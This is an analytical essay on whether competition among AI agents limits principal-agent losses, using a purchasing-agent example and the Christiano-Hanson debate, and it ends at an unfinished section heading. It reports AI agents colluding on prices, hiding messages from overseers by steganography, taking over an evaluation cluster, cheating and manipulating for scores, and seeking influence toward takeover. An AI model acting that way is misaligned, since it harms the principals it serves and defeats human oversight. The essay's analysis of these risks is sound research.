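# Competition and collusion among AI agents as a check on agency losses

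## Principals, agents and what delegation costs

The principal-agent problem can arise when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf. The agent usually knows things that the principal does not, and the two rarely have exactly the same aims, so the principal tends to get less than a perfectly faithful agent would deliver. Economists have studied the problem between patients and doctors, landlords and tenant farmers, and shareholders and managers. It now also arises with AI agents, which are software systems, mostly built on large language models, that take a general instruction and then plan and act with some independence.

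In human markets, rivalry often keeps such losses small. A firm that suspects its purchasing manager of carelessness can compare that manager with others and hire someone else. It is less clear whether rivalry among AI agents, and among the companies that build them, will protect principals in the same way. Copies of one model may share the same flaws, and agents that ought to compete may find ways to cooperate that harm others.

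### Hidden action and hidden information

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. For example, a firm that makes kitchen scales might delegate its purchasing to an AI agent. The firm sets a budget and states what it needs, such as a year's supply of cardboard boxes. The agent looks for suppliers, gathers quotes, negotiates and places the orders. The firm is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The company that builds the underlying model, or sells access to it, is the provider, and it has its own commercial interests.

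If the boxes turn out to be expensive, the firm cannot tell whether the agent contacted forty suppliers in a tight market or contacted three and stopped, because it sees the price but not the search. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called this hidden action and named two conditions for it: the principal cannot directly observe what the agent does, and the agent's conduct affects the outcome without completely determining it. If conduct alone determined the price, the firm could infer the conduct from the price.

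Hidden information is a different difficulty. The firm might watch every order go out and still be unable to judge it, because the agent has read quotes and specifications that nobody at the firm has read. Perhaps a thinner grade of cardboard would have done. The principal can then see the action, as Arrow put it, but does not know whether it was the most appropriate one. The two difficulties can lie close together. Arrow classed the doctor and the patient as a case of hidden action, since the patient cannot check how diligent the doctor is, but the patient cannot check precisely because the doctor knows more. (Textbooks often use the terms moral hazard and adverse selection instead. Arrow thought these insurance terms fitted only special cases.)

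Neither difficulty would matter if the principal and the agent had the same aims. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) treats conflicting objectives and dispersed information as the two basic ingredients of incentive theory. In its basic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer loses nothing by delegating.

Delegating to software may not remove the problem, even though a firm can log whatever a program does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons. A language model works from a context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at one time, and what an agent has read there does not automatically reach anyone else. The numerical weights that produce its behaviour are very hard to interpret, even for someone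 with access to them. And the explanation an agent gives for a choice is typically reconstructed afterwards, while the reasoning that led to the choice may stay hidden. The paper is mainly about systems in which an AI supervisor hands subtasks to other AI agents, so the purchasing agent may itself be a principal to the programs that collect its quotes. Better logs help, but somebody has to read them, and reading forty negotiations would use up much of what the firm hoped to save.

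Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare training an AI system to writing a contract. Neither can specify the right choice for every situation in advance, so the system can end up optimising something its designers did not intend. They note that buying agents could be systematically biased towards certain marketplaces, or that third parties could manipulate the agents' choices. They also observe that most people dislike work, while designers can ostensibly build AI agents that have no incentive to shirk. That would remove the most familiar human reason for doing a job badly, but not the other reasons.

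### Agency loss, agency rent and monopoly rent

Agency loss is everything the principal loses compared with using a perfectly faithful agent of the same ability. Suppose a faithful agent would have bought the year's boxes for $100,000. The firm's actual agent orders through a marketplace owned by the agent's provider and spends $106,000, and the firm pays an employee $2,000 to check a sample of the orders. The agency loss is $8,000, which includes the checking because a faithful agent would not need it. If the agent overpays because it is bad at forecasting cardboard prices, the extra cost is not agency loss, since a faithful agent with the same weakness would have cost the firm just as much.

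Definitions vary slightly. Rauba and colleagues use "agency loss" for the gap between the intended outcome and the realised one, which could also include the effects of incompetence. Jensen and Meckling's older term, "agency costs", is the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding, and the "residual loss" from decisions that still go against the principal's interest. Bonding means guaranteeing good conduct, for example with a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the example, monitoring comes to $2,000 and residual loss to $6,000.

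Agency rent is the part of the agency loss that the agent captures, meaning what it gets beyond the least it would accept for the work. An agent that receives 30 for work it would do for 10 earns a rent of 20. In the purchasing case, suppose that $2,000 of the overpayment goes to the provider as commission and the other $4,000 is spent on trucking boxes from farther away. If we count the agent and its provider as one side, the commission is the rent. The trucking and the checking are waste from which that side gains nothing, so a principal can lose a lot even when the rent is small.

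A firm may also pay 30 for work worth 10 because the provider has a monopoly. If one provider sells the only agent able to handle the firm's purchasing, it might charge 30 for an agent that costs 10 to run. The firm would pay the extra 20 even if it could see every step the agent took and found no fault. This is monopoly rent, and it comes from scarcity, not hidden behaviour. If the principal could see everything the agent does and knows, the agency rent would disappear, as long as the principal could set the terms, but the monopoly rent would remain. Jensen and Meckling likewise concluded that monopoly does not in itself increase agency costs, because the owners of a monopoly have the same reason to monitor their managers as other owners do. In practice the two rents often occur together, since a principal with no alternative provider has little with which to threaten a careless agent.

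"The least it would accept" is hard to apply to a system that draws no wage and takes every job it gets. A sensible baseline is what the task itself uses up, and the rent is whatever the agent obtains beyond that. The rent might be computing power, if the purchasing agent uses the firm's account to run searches unrelated to boxes. It might be money, if unspent budget stays in an account that the agent controls. It might be influence, such as standing authority to sign contracts, or a purchasing process that nobody else at the firm can still run. Influence matters most in a scenario from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which the ordinary gains of AI systems build up until those systems have more influence over the future than people do. Or the gain may go to the provider, as with the sale steered to the provider's own marketplace, which requires only that the provider have a commercial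 motive.

### Who competes with whom

Competitive discipline is the limit on agency losses that comes from the principal's ability to compare agents and switch between them. In relative performance evaluation, for example, the principal pays or chooses an agent based on how its results compare with those of others doing similar work. If the firm splits its order between two agents and one pays a tenth more for the same boxes in the same month, that agent can no longer credibly blame a tight market for the higher price.

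How well competition disciplines the firm's agents depends on what the firm can switch between. The number of agents on offer is a poor guide to the number of independent alternatives. Five purchasing services that bid for the firm's business are rival agents, but they may all run on the same model. Models are rivals when the firm, or the service it hires, can replace one with another that behaves differently. Providers are rivals when they are companies with separate owners and separate interests. A provider may sell several models, so a firm that moves from a provider's larger model to its smaller one has changed models but not providers. If the problem lay in the provider's marketplace, the move may achieve nothing.

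Competition among principals does less to limit agency losses than competition among agents. Jensen and Meckling held that rival candidates for a manager's job limit how far the manager can stray from the owners' interests, and that the cheaper a manager is to replace, the less the manager strays. They argued that competition in the product market does not have the same effect, because a firm survives if its competitors' agency costs are as high as its own. If every maker of kitchen scales overpays for boxes through the same sort of agent, none has a cost advantage that would force the others to improve.

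### How rivalry can fail

Competitive discipline can break down even when agents do not cooperate. This can happen through a common fault, a flaw that several agents have because of a shared cause. If all five purchasing services run on a model that learned in training to overlook small suppliers, all five will overlook them, and comparing the services won't reveal the flaw. Agents that run on different models can also share a flaw through model lineage, the descent of one model from another through shared base weights or through training on its outputs. The flaw can then appear in products with different names and sellers. Hadfield and Koh suggest that where firms across the economy use copies of one agent, its mistakes may be more correlated than human mistakes and so may not cancel out.

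Collusion is cooperation among supposed rivals that raises their joint gain at someone else's expense. In tacit collusion, agents coordinate by watching and reacting to one another, without messages or an agreement. For example, two selling agents might post prices every morning and match each other's cuts until neither cuts any more and prices stay high. In explicit collusion, the agents arrange the same thing by message, with one proposing a price and the other accepting. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) make this distinction for human cartels as well, between secret meetings or written agreements and firms matching each other's moves.

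A common fault among AI agents can look like a conspiracy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey of how systems of several AI agents go wrong, notes that two agents' decisions may become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. It adds that the distinction between tacit and explicit collusion may break down for agents that communicate very differently from people. A firm that receives five identical high quotes cannot tell from the quotes alone whether the agents have an explicit agreement, are coordinating tacitly or have a common fault, and the remedies differ. Blocking the agents' messages would disrupt an explicit agreement, but not tacit coordination or a common fault. To deal with a common fault, the firm needs an agent not derived from the same model.

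### Collusion for a principal and against one

Collusion always harms someone, but not always the agents' own principals. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports an earlier definition, from Foxabbott and colleagues, under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. The paper's own definition is looser and requires only that at least one party outside the group end up strictly worse off. Under either definition, it is useful to identify the victim in each case of collusion.

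Suppose the box suppliers also use AI agents to set their prices. Economists compare such prices with a competitive benchmark, the price each seller would set to maximize its own profit in a single round, given the others' prices. If the suppliers' agents keep prices above that benchmark, the maker of kitchen scales pays more and the suppliers earn more. Leaving the law aside, those agents have served their principals well. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which the company Andon Labs had the model Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business, Vending-Bench. The model proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". An owner interested only in profit would have had little reason to object.

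Judging by the surveys, most experiments on collusion among AI agents test this kind, usually with pricing agents in a simulated market. Idowu and colleagues describe two broad strands of work: coordination on prices, and steganography, in which agents hide messages inside ordinary text so that an overseer misses them. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cited only a few studies of agents built on language models, and it found that work on preventing collusion was limited to a narrow range of purely economic settings. Pricing experiments bear on agency losses only indirectly. They can show that agents are able to coordinate with a rival in pursuit of the goal their principals set, but coordinating against those principals' interests is a further step.

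Agents can collude against their principal. The maker of kitchen scales gives half its purchasing to each of two agents and compares the results. If the agents agree to search less thoroughly, the comparison won't reveal it. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (2021) models a more extreme case, in which two agents of different ability work for one principal. The stronger agent does all the work, at the level it would choose if it were the principal's only supplier, and gives part of its pay to the weaker agent, which does nothing. The arrangement holds only if some side payment leaves both agents willing to take part, which depends on their abilities.

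*Colosseum* (2026) provides a way to audit language-model agents for a related kind of collusion. The designer sets an objective for the agents' shared task, but a coalition of two or more agents pursues a different objective, hidden from the designer, while still taking part in the common procedure. The audit measures how far the result falls short of the best possible result on the designer's objective.

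A single deal can also involve both kinds of collusion. If the firm's purchasing agent takes a kickback from a supplier's agent in return for a large order, the purchasing agent has colluded against its principal, while the supplier's agent has colluded on behalf of its principal.

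## The argument that rivalry keeps AI agents in check

Much of the argument over whether rivalry can restrain AI agents goes back to a 2019 exchange between Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano described how AI systems could take control from people without a sudden coup. Hanson answered that this was a claim about agency losses, and that economists had studied such losses for decades without finding anything so severe. The exchange contains most parts of the case for competition, though neither of them set it out in full.

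### Christiano's two scenarios

The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, since it lets people search an enormous number of strategies for ones that raise a measurable score. Institutions would then improve their measured results while getting less of what they want. A police force trying to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves.

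Christiano thought people would repair such problems for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses, but that this job would eventually become too complex for human reasoning. People would then hand it to systems that themselves learn by trial and error and pursue some measurable goal. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and in the short term the loss of control would look much like corporate lobbying or the principal-agent problems of human institutions.

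The second half is about systems that seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that sought influence would score well because performing well is a good way to gain it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He was worried because many different goals would make influence useful, while the goal that designers intend is a narrow target. But training changes successful systems little by little, so it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before any system was sophisticated enough to fake it.

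Influence-seeking systems would behave well at first, because being useful would gain them influence. This could change once society could no longer recover from what Christiano called a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems break down together. The systems would then gain more by controlling whatever was left after a catastrophe than by continuing to cooperate. A war or a serious cyberattack might trigger such a failure.

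Christiano wrote that influence-seeking patterns tend to dominate large systems "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". He argued that whoever suppresses them needs to understand more than the influence-seekers do. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, other AI systems will have to do the suppressing, and those may start seeking influence too.

He said much less about competition. He did not specify who would compete with whom, or why the rivals would not be influence-seekers as well. He also named competitive economies, alongside natural ecosystems, as places where "greedy" patterns arise. The two remarks are compatible, because competition can produce a company obsessed with growth and the company's competitors can still limit how far it grows. But rivalry might therefore restrain each influence-seeking system while favouring influence-seeking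 in general.

### Hanson's reply

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson took Christiano to be claiming that as AI agents became more capable, they would extract so much more rent, and serve people so much worse, that people would end up catastrophically worse off than before. He set aside an older worry that AI systems might earn income from useful work, save it and eventually own most capital, which could happen without any agency failure.

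Hanson found it more plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity. When people do twice as much through agents, they get about twice the value, lose about twice as much and pay about twice the rent. Suppose faithful agents would produce 100 for their principals, but actual agents lose 10 of it, leaving 90. If better agents double both the potential value and the loss, the principals keep 180. They would be worse off than before only if the loss rose above 110, which is 55% of the potential value instead of 10%. Hanson knew of nothing in the academic literature on agency that supported such a jump.

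He also disputed the idea that intelligence makes agents harder to control. Economists' models typically assume that agents reason perfectly in every situation, yet these models usually produce "limited and modest agency rents and failures". He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average by choosing a more capable adviser, or from a more capable pool of candidates, and suspected that the child would do better.

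Hanson wrote that agency relations are more difficult when neither the principal nor other agents can see what an agent knows and does, when information about outcomes is noisy, when agents are more unique, and when agents "can more easily coordinate". He did not compare AI agents with human ones on each condition. Some of the differences support his argument. For example, a provider can run a thousand copies of a model, none of which is unique. But copies may also coordinate more easily than human strangers do, which would make agency more difficult. Hanson claimed that smarter agents are no more troublesome "all else equal", and a firm that replaces human agents with AI agents changes several of these conditions at once.

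Hanson placed the burden of argument on anyone who thought AI agents were radically different from the agents economists had studied. Other writers later described him as saying that the literature gave strong evidence against very high rents, but he held to his more modest position.

### Weak principals and unenforceable contracts

Christiano replied in the comments that economists' models assume both the principal and the agent are perfectly rational. He argued that a principal who reasons less well than the agent is in much the same position as one who lacks information the agent has, so agency costs rise. Another commenter pointed out that a fully rational principal can always refuse to delegate. The standard model therefore cannot show a principal made worse off by delegating, whatever the agent is like. If that is right, disasters are absent from these models partly because of how economists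 build them.

Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information, such as information about the agent's ability and effort, cause agency failures, and he saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of it. He added that some models combine a principal of limited rationality with a perfectly rational agent, and that these do not show huge additional rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, Hanson offered search links and three papers, but the reader reported that in all three the principal was either fully rational or no more limited than the agent.

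Christiano also changed the story of the young king so that the king of the neighbouring kingdom gets much smarter advisers. He wrote that this leaves the child worse off, because to keep up, the child has to defer more and more to advisers whose work has become too complex for a child to follow. In this version, principals who compete with each other come to depend more on their agents.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong looked for historical examples of young kings. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. In the Siamese kingdom of Ayutthaya, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists rarely study such betrayals because they work on settings in which strong institutions punish gross misconduct. A contract restrains an agent only if somebody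 can enforce it. According to Armstrong, Hanson's conclusion therefore depended on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI agents from abusing their position, which Armstrong did not think we could count on.

Hanson replied that a few betrayals in history do not show that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. He added that plenty of the agency literature does not assume enforceable contracts, and that people use it in law, sociology and political science as well as in economics. His point about averages is fair. Ministers and generals have overthrown many adult rulers too, so Armstrong's examples would count against Hanson only if children lost their thrones more often. But the average may be the wrong measure, because more capable agents could serve most principals better while the few that betray them do far more damage. Even a single betrayal by a powerful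 enough agent could matter a great deal.

### Carlier and Davidson's assessment

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson report asking Christiano whether his scenario required extremely high agency rents. He did not think so. He said ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, giving people, until then the only power on Earth, a competitor. He compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. He added that people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their short-term wealth.

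This answer removes much of the disagreement. If AI agents take a modest cut of a very large number of transactions, the proportional losses Hanson expected would be enough for principals to lose much of their influence, even though they may be richer than ever. Carlier and Davidson still thought Hanson's reading of the original post was reasonable, since some of its wording suggests that things get worse in absolute terms. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on their draft, seems to have read the post the same way, and objected that life has kept improving since the industrial revolution even as people have relied more on proxies. Hanson insisted that a story about manipulation and getting what one measures was about agency failure, not relative wealth.

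Christiano and Hanson did agree that AI systems would need agency rents to get rich. Without rents, most of the wealth from AI would go to the systems' owners. The size of the rents therefore matters on either view, as does anything that might reduce them.

Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and spoke to several contract theorists, but found only two papers that model a principal whose reasoning is more limited than the agent's. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that the questions economists had been asking did not usually require such a model. The results of existing models can also depend heavily on their exact assumptions. A finding about one task may not apply to another, and there is probably no general answer to how large the rents of AI agents will be.

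Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Daniel Garrett, another economist, described a principal who pays for lower carbon dioxide emissions and expects the agent to capture carbon. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also lower emissions but would indirectly kill everyone, the principal may be paying the agent to use it. Garrett thought economists had paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows immediately from assuming that the principal is unaware of an action. He added that the literature should not be read as ruling them out. Hanson disagreed, replying that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. If models that leave this out failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, he argued, economists would have had good reason to fill the gap.

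Carlier and Davidson were less worried than Armstrong about contracts. They thought contracts would be enforceable as long as AI systems were about as smart as people, or if powerful AI systems did the enforcing. They also argued that people would quickly stop using AI agents that they could not hold to an agreement. This last claim is open to doubt, because the maker of kitchen scales might well keep such an agent if the losses were small and it still saved money overall. Christiano's young king also cannot easily dismiss his advisers while the neighbouring king keeps his.

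Carlier and Davidson make the most direct case for competition. They argue that AI agents might face more of it than human workers do, because an AI system is easy to copy and run, whereas a skilled worker can pass on a skill only by slow teaching. According to an economics paper they quote, *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents*, a principal who can hold an auction among "otherwise identical" agents can pick the one with "the smallest incentive problem" and so pay the smallest rent.

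The auction works in this way only if the agents are equally able but differ in how far their interests depart from the principal's. Copies of one model are likely to be the same in both respects, so copying adds bidders without giving the principal a more faithful one to choose. The extra bidders might still push down the price, but whether bidding can remove agency rents altogether is a separate question. After Wei Dai, a commenter, pressed the authors on this question, they changed their claim that agents "will" get some rents to "could".

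### Later statements

Davidson returned to these questions in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on a paper about how people might lose influence without any AI system setting out to seize power. He considered AI systems that are persistently but only mildly misaligned, compared the result with the first half of Christiano's scenario, and judged that it was perhaps plausible. He doubted, however, that AI systems would become rich. Even if they earned wages, more computing power is quick to produce, so wages might fall to subsistence level and leave most income with the human owners of capital. Nor did he see why competition would push people to let AI systems own capital. A person can compete just as well by having AI systems invest that person's own money, with no supervision at all. (An arrangement without supervision is also one in which a misaligned agent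 could take a good deal, and Davidson's doubts apply mainly to agents that do not sabotage their owners.)

Davidson then tried to construct the strongest version of the scenario, and competition drives it. He imagined about 20 frontier AI companies in several geopolitical blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models for particular markets. To gain an advantage over other people, customers hand more control to AI systems that spend part of their effort on goals of their own. Providers sell systems that flatter users and play down the long-term risks, because customers prefer this. The few people who object must use the same systems to keep their share of the economy. In this scenario, having many providers does not protect anyone, because they compete to supply something that is bad for their customers as a group.

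Christiano has become much more pessimistic. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, in which he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. In 2019 he had left open how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He now argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

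One of his examples is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their evaluation. This kind of failure is a problem for the argument about rivalry, because a principal who wants to choose the better of two agents has to be able to trust their scores.

Christiano has also shortened his timeline. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake was to expect slower progress, and that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Competitive discipline takes time, because principals have to try agents, compare them and learn which ones to avoid. What they learn about one generation of models may be of limited use with the next. Principals also still face pressure from rivals that use AI. According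 to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano said in the same lecture series that there are risks in not using AI systems while other companies and nations use them.

### The five premises

The case for competition can now be put together from these pieces. An AI agent that takes too much or delivers too little will lose the work to a rival, so agents and their providers have a reason to serve principals well, and agency losses stay small. This conclusion needs five premises:

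1. Substitutes exist and switching is cheap. The maker of kitchen scales can move its purchasing to another agent without losing its records or rebuilding the way it buys.
2. The principal can judge the results, at least well enough to tell a better agent from a worse one.
3. The agents' faults differ. If one agent overlooks small suppliers, another finds them.
4. The agents act independently. Each tries to win the work, and they do not coordinate, tacitly or by explicit agreement, to search less or to charge more.
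5. Agents and providers do not turn their rents into power that outlasts the contest. An agent that does well this year cannot use its gains to make itself impossible to replace next year.

A principal who can judge results well and switch agents easily will know when to dismiss a bad agent and be able to do so. The replacement is likely to be better if the agents have different faults and act independently. If the premise about lasting power also holds, all this will remain possible in the future. None of the premises has to hold perfectly, but a serious failure of any one can undo the benefit of the others.

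The participants in the dispute gave these premises very unequal attention. They disagreed most about the principal's ability to judge, both in Christiano's account of proxies and in the argument about principals who are less rational than their agents. That question remained unsettled because hardly any models of such principals existed. On substitutes, the participants observed that AI systems are easy to copy. This point is about the supply of agents and does not show that a firm can cheaply leave the agent it already has.

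Nobody defended the premise that the agents' faults differ, and neither side offered evidence on how similar the faults of real AI systems are. Christiano assumes in his account of correlated failure that many systems can go wrong together, while Carlier and Davidson assume in their auction analysis that a principal can find an agent with a smaller incentive problem than the rest. The agents' independence got even less discussion. Hanson said that easy coordination makes agency harder, but nobody pursued the point.

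Carlier and Davidson wrote in 2020 that there did not seem to be any research on rent extraction by AI agents. A later comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment in which Phelps and Ranson found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. The experiment is evidence that conflicts of interest occur, but it did not study rivalry between agents.

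The premise about lasting power matters most to Christiano's scenario, but the economic literature that Hanson relied on does not address it. Carlier and Davidson noted that principal-agent models are about how much rent agents can extract, not what the agents do with it afterwards. They also mentioned that some AI systems stop running when a task is finished, which makes it hard for them to carry gains forward. A purchasing agent that keeps its budget and its authority to sign contracts from one year to the next does not have this limit.

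## How rivalry lowers agency rents, and which rents it leaves

The case for competition assumes that principals have substitutes for their agents and can switch to them easily. Substitutes reduce agency rents in several fairly well-understood ways, but economists also know of a rent that survives however many bidders there are. How much competition helps users of AI depends on the market for AI models, where researchers have measured prices, entry and switching in some detail.

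### Underbidding, exit and entry

A provider with a monopoly on purchasing agents loses its monopoly rent once a rival offers an equally good agent for less. It has to match the offer or lose the customer, and the price falls until neither can go lower. This competition has less effect on what an agent does once it has the job, because the providers are bidding on price. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, suggest that some AI agents may charge users nothing and earn money from advertising, or from related products such as phones and deliveries. A free purchasing agent could still cost its user a lot if it sent orders to whichever supplier paid its provider the most.

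After an agent has started work, a firm that sees poor results can exit by moving its orders to a rival. The agent is therefore safe only while the extra losses it causes, compared with the rival, are smaller than the cost of moving. If teaching a new agent the firm's requirements would cost $5,000, an agent that wastes $4,000 more than its rival would can keep the job.

The threat of exit also works only if the agent, or its provider, has something to lose. An agent that earns no more than its costs is no worse off when the principal leaves. Economists use this idea to explain efficiency wages, which *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes as high wages that employers pay because incentives matter so much. The worker behaves well to keep a job worth having. The threat of exit can therefore reduce waste and careless work, but the agent must keep a rent that it would lose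 if the principal switched.

High rents also attract entry. A company that sees purchasing services earning large margins can build a competing one, and existing services may keep their margins low to discourage new entrants. A new agent might also be more faithful than the old ones, but it has no record with the firm, so the firm has to hire it to find out.

### Why bidding does not remove every rent

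In a standard model, agents earn a rent even under perfect competition. Wei Dai had asked where agency rents come from, since agents should bid against each other until no rent is left, and any remaining rent would look like monopoly rent. The model gives a stronger answer than one earlier reply, which was that removing all rents would take nearly perfect competition and real markets rarely reach it. The model assumes limited liability, meaning that an agent cannot lose more than it owns. The agent in the model owns nothing, so its pay can never fall below zero.

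Suppose the firm wants its boxes at or below a target price. A thorough search uses resources worth 10 to the agent, perhaps computing time, and raises the chance of hitting the target from 0.6 to 0.9. The firm sees whether the agent hit the target but not how thoroughly it searched. It offers a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure.

- An agent that searches thoroughly expects 0.9*b* − 10.
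- An agent that shirks expects 0.6*b*.
- Searching is at least as good as shirking when 0.3*b* is 10 or more, so the bonus must be at least 10/0.3, or 33.3.

With that bonus, the agent's expected pay is 0.9 × 33.3 = 30. The work costs it 10, which leaves a rent of 20. An agent that shirked would still hit the target by luck six times in ten, so it would also expect 20 (0.6 × 33.3). The rent arises because the firm has to make honest work at least as attractive as shirking and collecting the bonus by luck.

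Now a rival offers to do the job for a bonus of 20. It would expect to earn 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 by searching thoroughly and 12 by shirking, so it would shirk, whatever it promised beforehand. If hitting the target is worth 200 to the firm, the original contract leaves the firm with 180 − 30 = 150 and the cheaper one leaves it with 120 − 12 = 108, so the firm refuses the lower bid. More bidders would not help, because each would face the same choice once it had the job.

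The principal can lose even when the agent's rent is low. Suppose hitting the target is worth only 60. Paying the bonus of 33.3 would leave the firm with 54 − 30 = 24, while paying nothing and accepting a lazy search would leave it with 36. The firm therefore pays no bonus, and the agent earns no rent. A faithful agent would have searched thoroughly, at a cost of 10, and left the firm with 44. The agency loss is the difference of 8, which goes to neither the firm nor the agent.

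Better monitoring reduces the rent directly. If the firm found a measure of success that a shirker would meet only 30% of the time and a thorough agent still 90%, the bonus would have to be 10/0.6, or 16.7. Expected pay would be 15 and the rent 5. Rivals' results can improve monitoring by giving the firm more information, even when their bids cannot reduce the rent.

### Comparing agents that share their luck

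Relative performance evaluation works by subtracting the luck that agents share, such as a pulp shortage that raises the price of boxes for everyone.

*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) adds a second agent to the limited-liability model. To extend the numbers above in the same way, suppose the firm pays an agent only if it hits the target and the other agent misses. If both agents search thoroughly and their luck is unrelated, this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they share some of their luck, they succeed and fail together more often, and the probability might fall to 0.06. An agent that shirks while the other works would then win with probability 0.03. Effort therefore adds 0.03 to the chance of winning, so the prize has to be 10/0.03, or about 333. A hardworking agent wins it 6% of the time and expects 20. After the effort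 cost of 10, its rent is 10, half of what it was when the firm judged each agent separately.

In this model, competition saves the firm money only because the agents share the same luck. When both hit the target, the month may have been easy, but when only one does, an easy market cannot be the reason. If their luck were unrelated, the contest would cost the firm 30 per agent, as before. Fleckinger and colleagues connect this result to Bengt Holmström's 1979 proof that a principal should use any additional signal that carries information about the agent's effort.

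Contests also adjust automatically when conditions change for everyone, as Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1983, so the firm would not have to revise its target after a pulp shortage. Fleckinger and colleagues explain that a principal who judges the work may understate its quality to avoid paying bonuses. If the firm has promised a fixed prize to the better agent, it saves nothing by marking both down.

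Fleckinger and colleagues find that the principal does better to reward joint results than to pay by comparison when one agent's effort helps the other succeed, as when one finds suppliers and the other negotiates with them. Comparison also cancels out any faults the agents share, along with their shared luck. And it gives them a reason to collude, since in the example each would expect 70 if both shirked, compared with a net 10 if both worked.

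A principal can sometimes use comparisons between agents even when it cannot switch from one to another. In yardstick competition, which Andrei Shleifer analysed in 1985, a regulator oversees several local monopolies, such as water companies that never compete for the same household. The regulator bases each company's price on the costs of the others, so a company keeps what it saves by cutting its own costs and cannot pass on any increase. Fleckinger and colleagues report that the British water regulator, Ofwat, uses such statistical comparisons to set price caps.

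Firms that use AI agents could do something similar by pooling their results. Even if the maker of kitchen scales could not leave its purchasing agent, it might learn that similar firms pay 8% less for boxes. It could then threaten not to renew the contract on the old terms. The comparison would be fair only if those firms bought similar boxes in similar quantities, and the threat would be weak if the provider knew the firm could not leave.

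### Bonds, and who could post one for an AI agent

Bidding can remove the remaining rent if the agents have something to pledge. Suppose the agent deposits 20 with the firm and loses the deposit if it misses the target. The firm can then reduce the payment for success to 13.3. The agent is still 33.3 better off if it succeeds than if it fails, so it has enough reason to search. On average it receives 0.9 × 13.3 − 0.1 × 20 = 10, which is the cost of the work.

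Rival agents can now compete by offering bigger deposits. Each extra unit of deposit takes one unit off the rent until none is left. An agent that owns only 12 can bring its rent down to 8 and no further. Wei Dai was therefore right about a large class of models. Where pay can fall as low as the principal likes, hidden action leaves the agent no rent, and the rent appears only when there is a floor under the agent's pay. (An agent that dislikes risk would want extra pay for accepting the deposit, because even a hardworking agent loses it one time in ten.)

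An AI agent ordinarily owns nothing, but its provider usually has assets. If the danger is that the provider saves money by cutting the search short, a bond from the provider works as it does in the model, since the provider controls the search and would lose the money. Large providers could easily afford this. A start-up that sells a purchasing service built on someone else's AI model might not be able to, so requiring large bonds would also discourage entry. An insurer could pledge the money instead, but it would need its own way to monitor the agent.

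A provider's bond is less effective if the agent pursues something its provider never intended. The provider would have a reason to test and retrain the agent, but the agent itself might not care about the lost deposit. Hadfield and Koh leave open what legal infrastructure would give AI agents an incentive to behave well. One possibility would be to let an agent hold money and post its own bond. That might help if the agent cared about the money, but savings would also make it easier for the agent to turn its rents into lasting power, and the case for competition assumes that agents do not do this.

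Someone also has to decide whether the agent has forfeited the bond. If the firm decides, it has a reason to declare failure. A neutral party could hold the bond and check the price of the boxes against the target. Judging success would be much harder for work such as legal advice, where results may take years to appear.

### What copying changes

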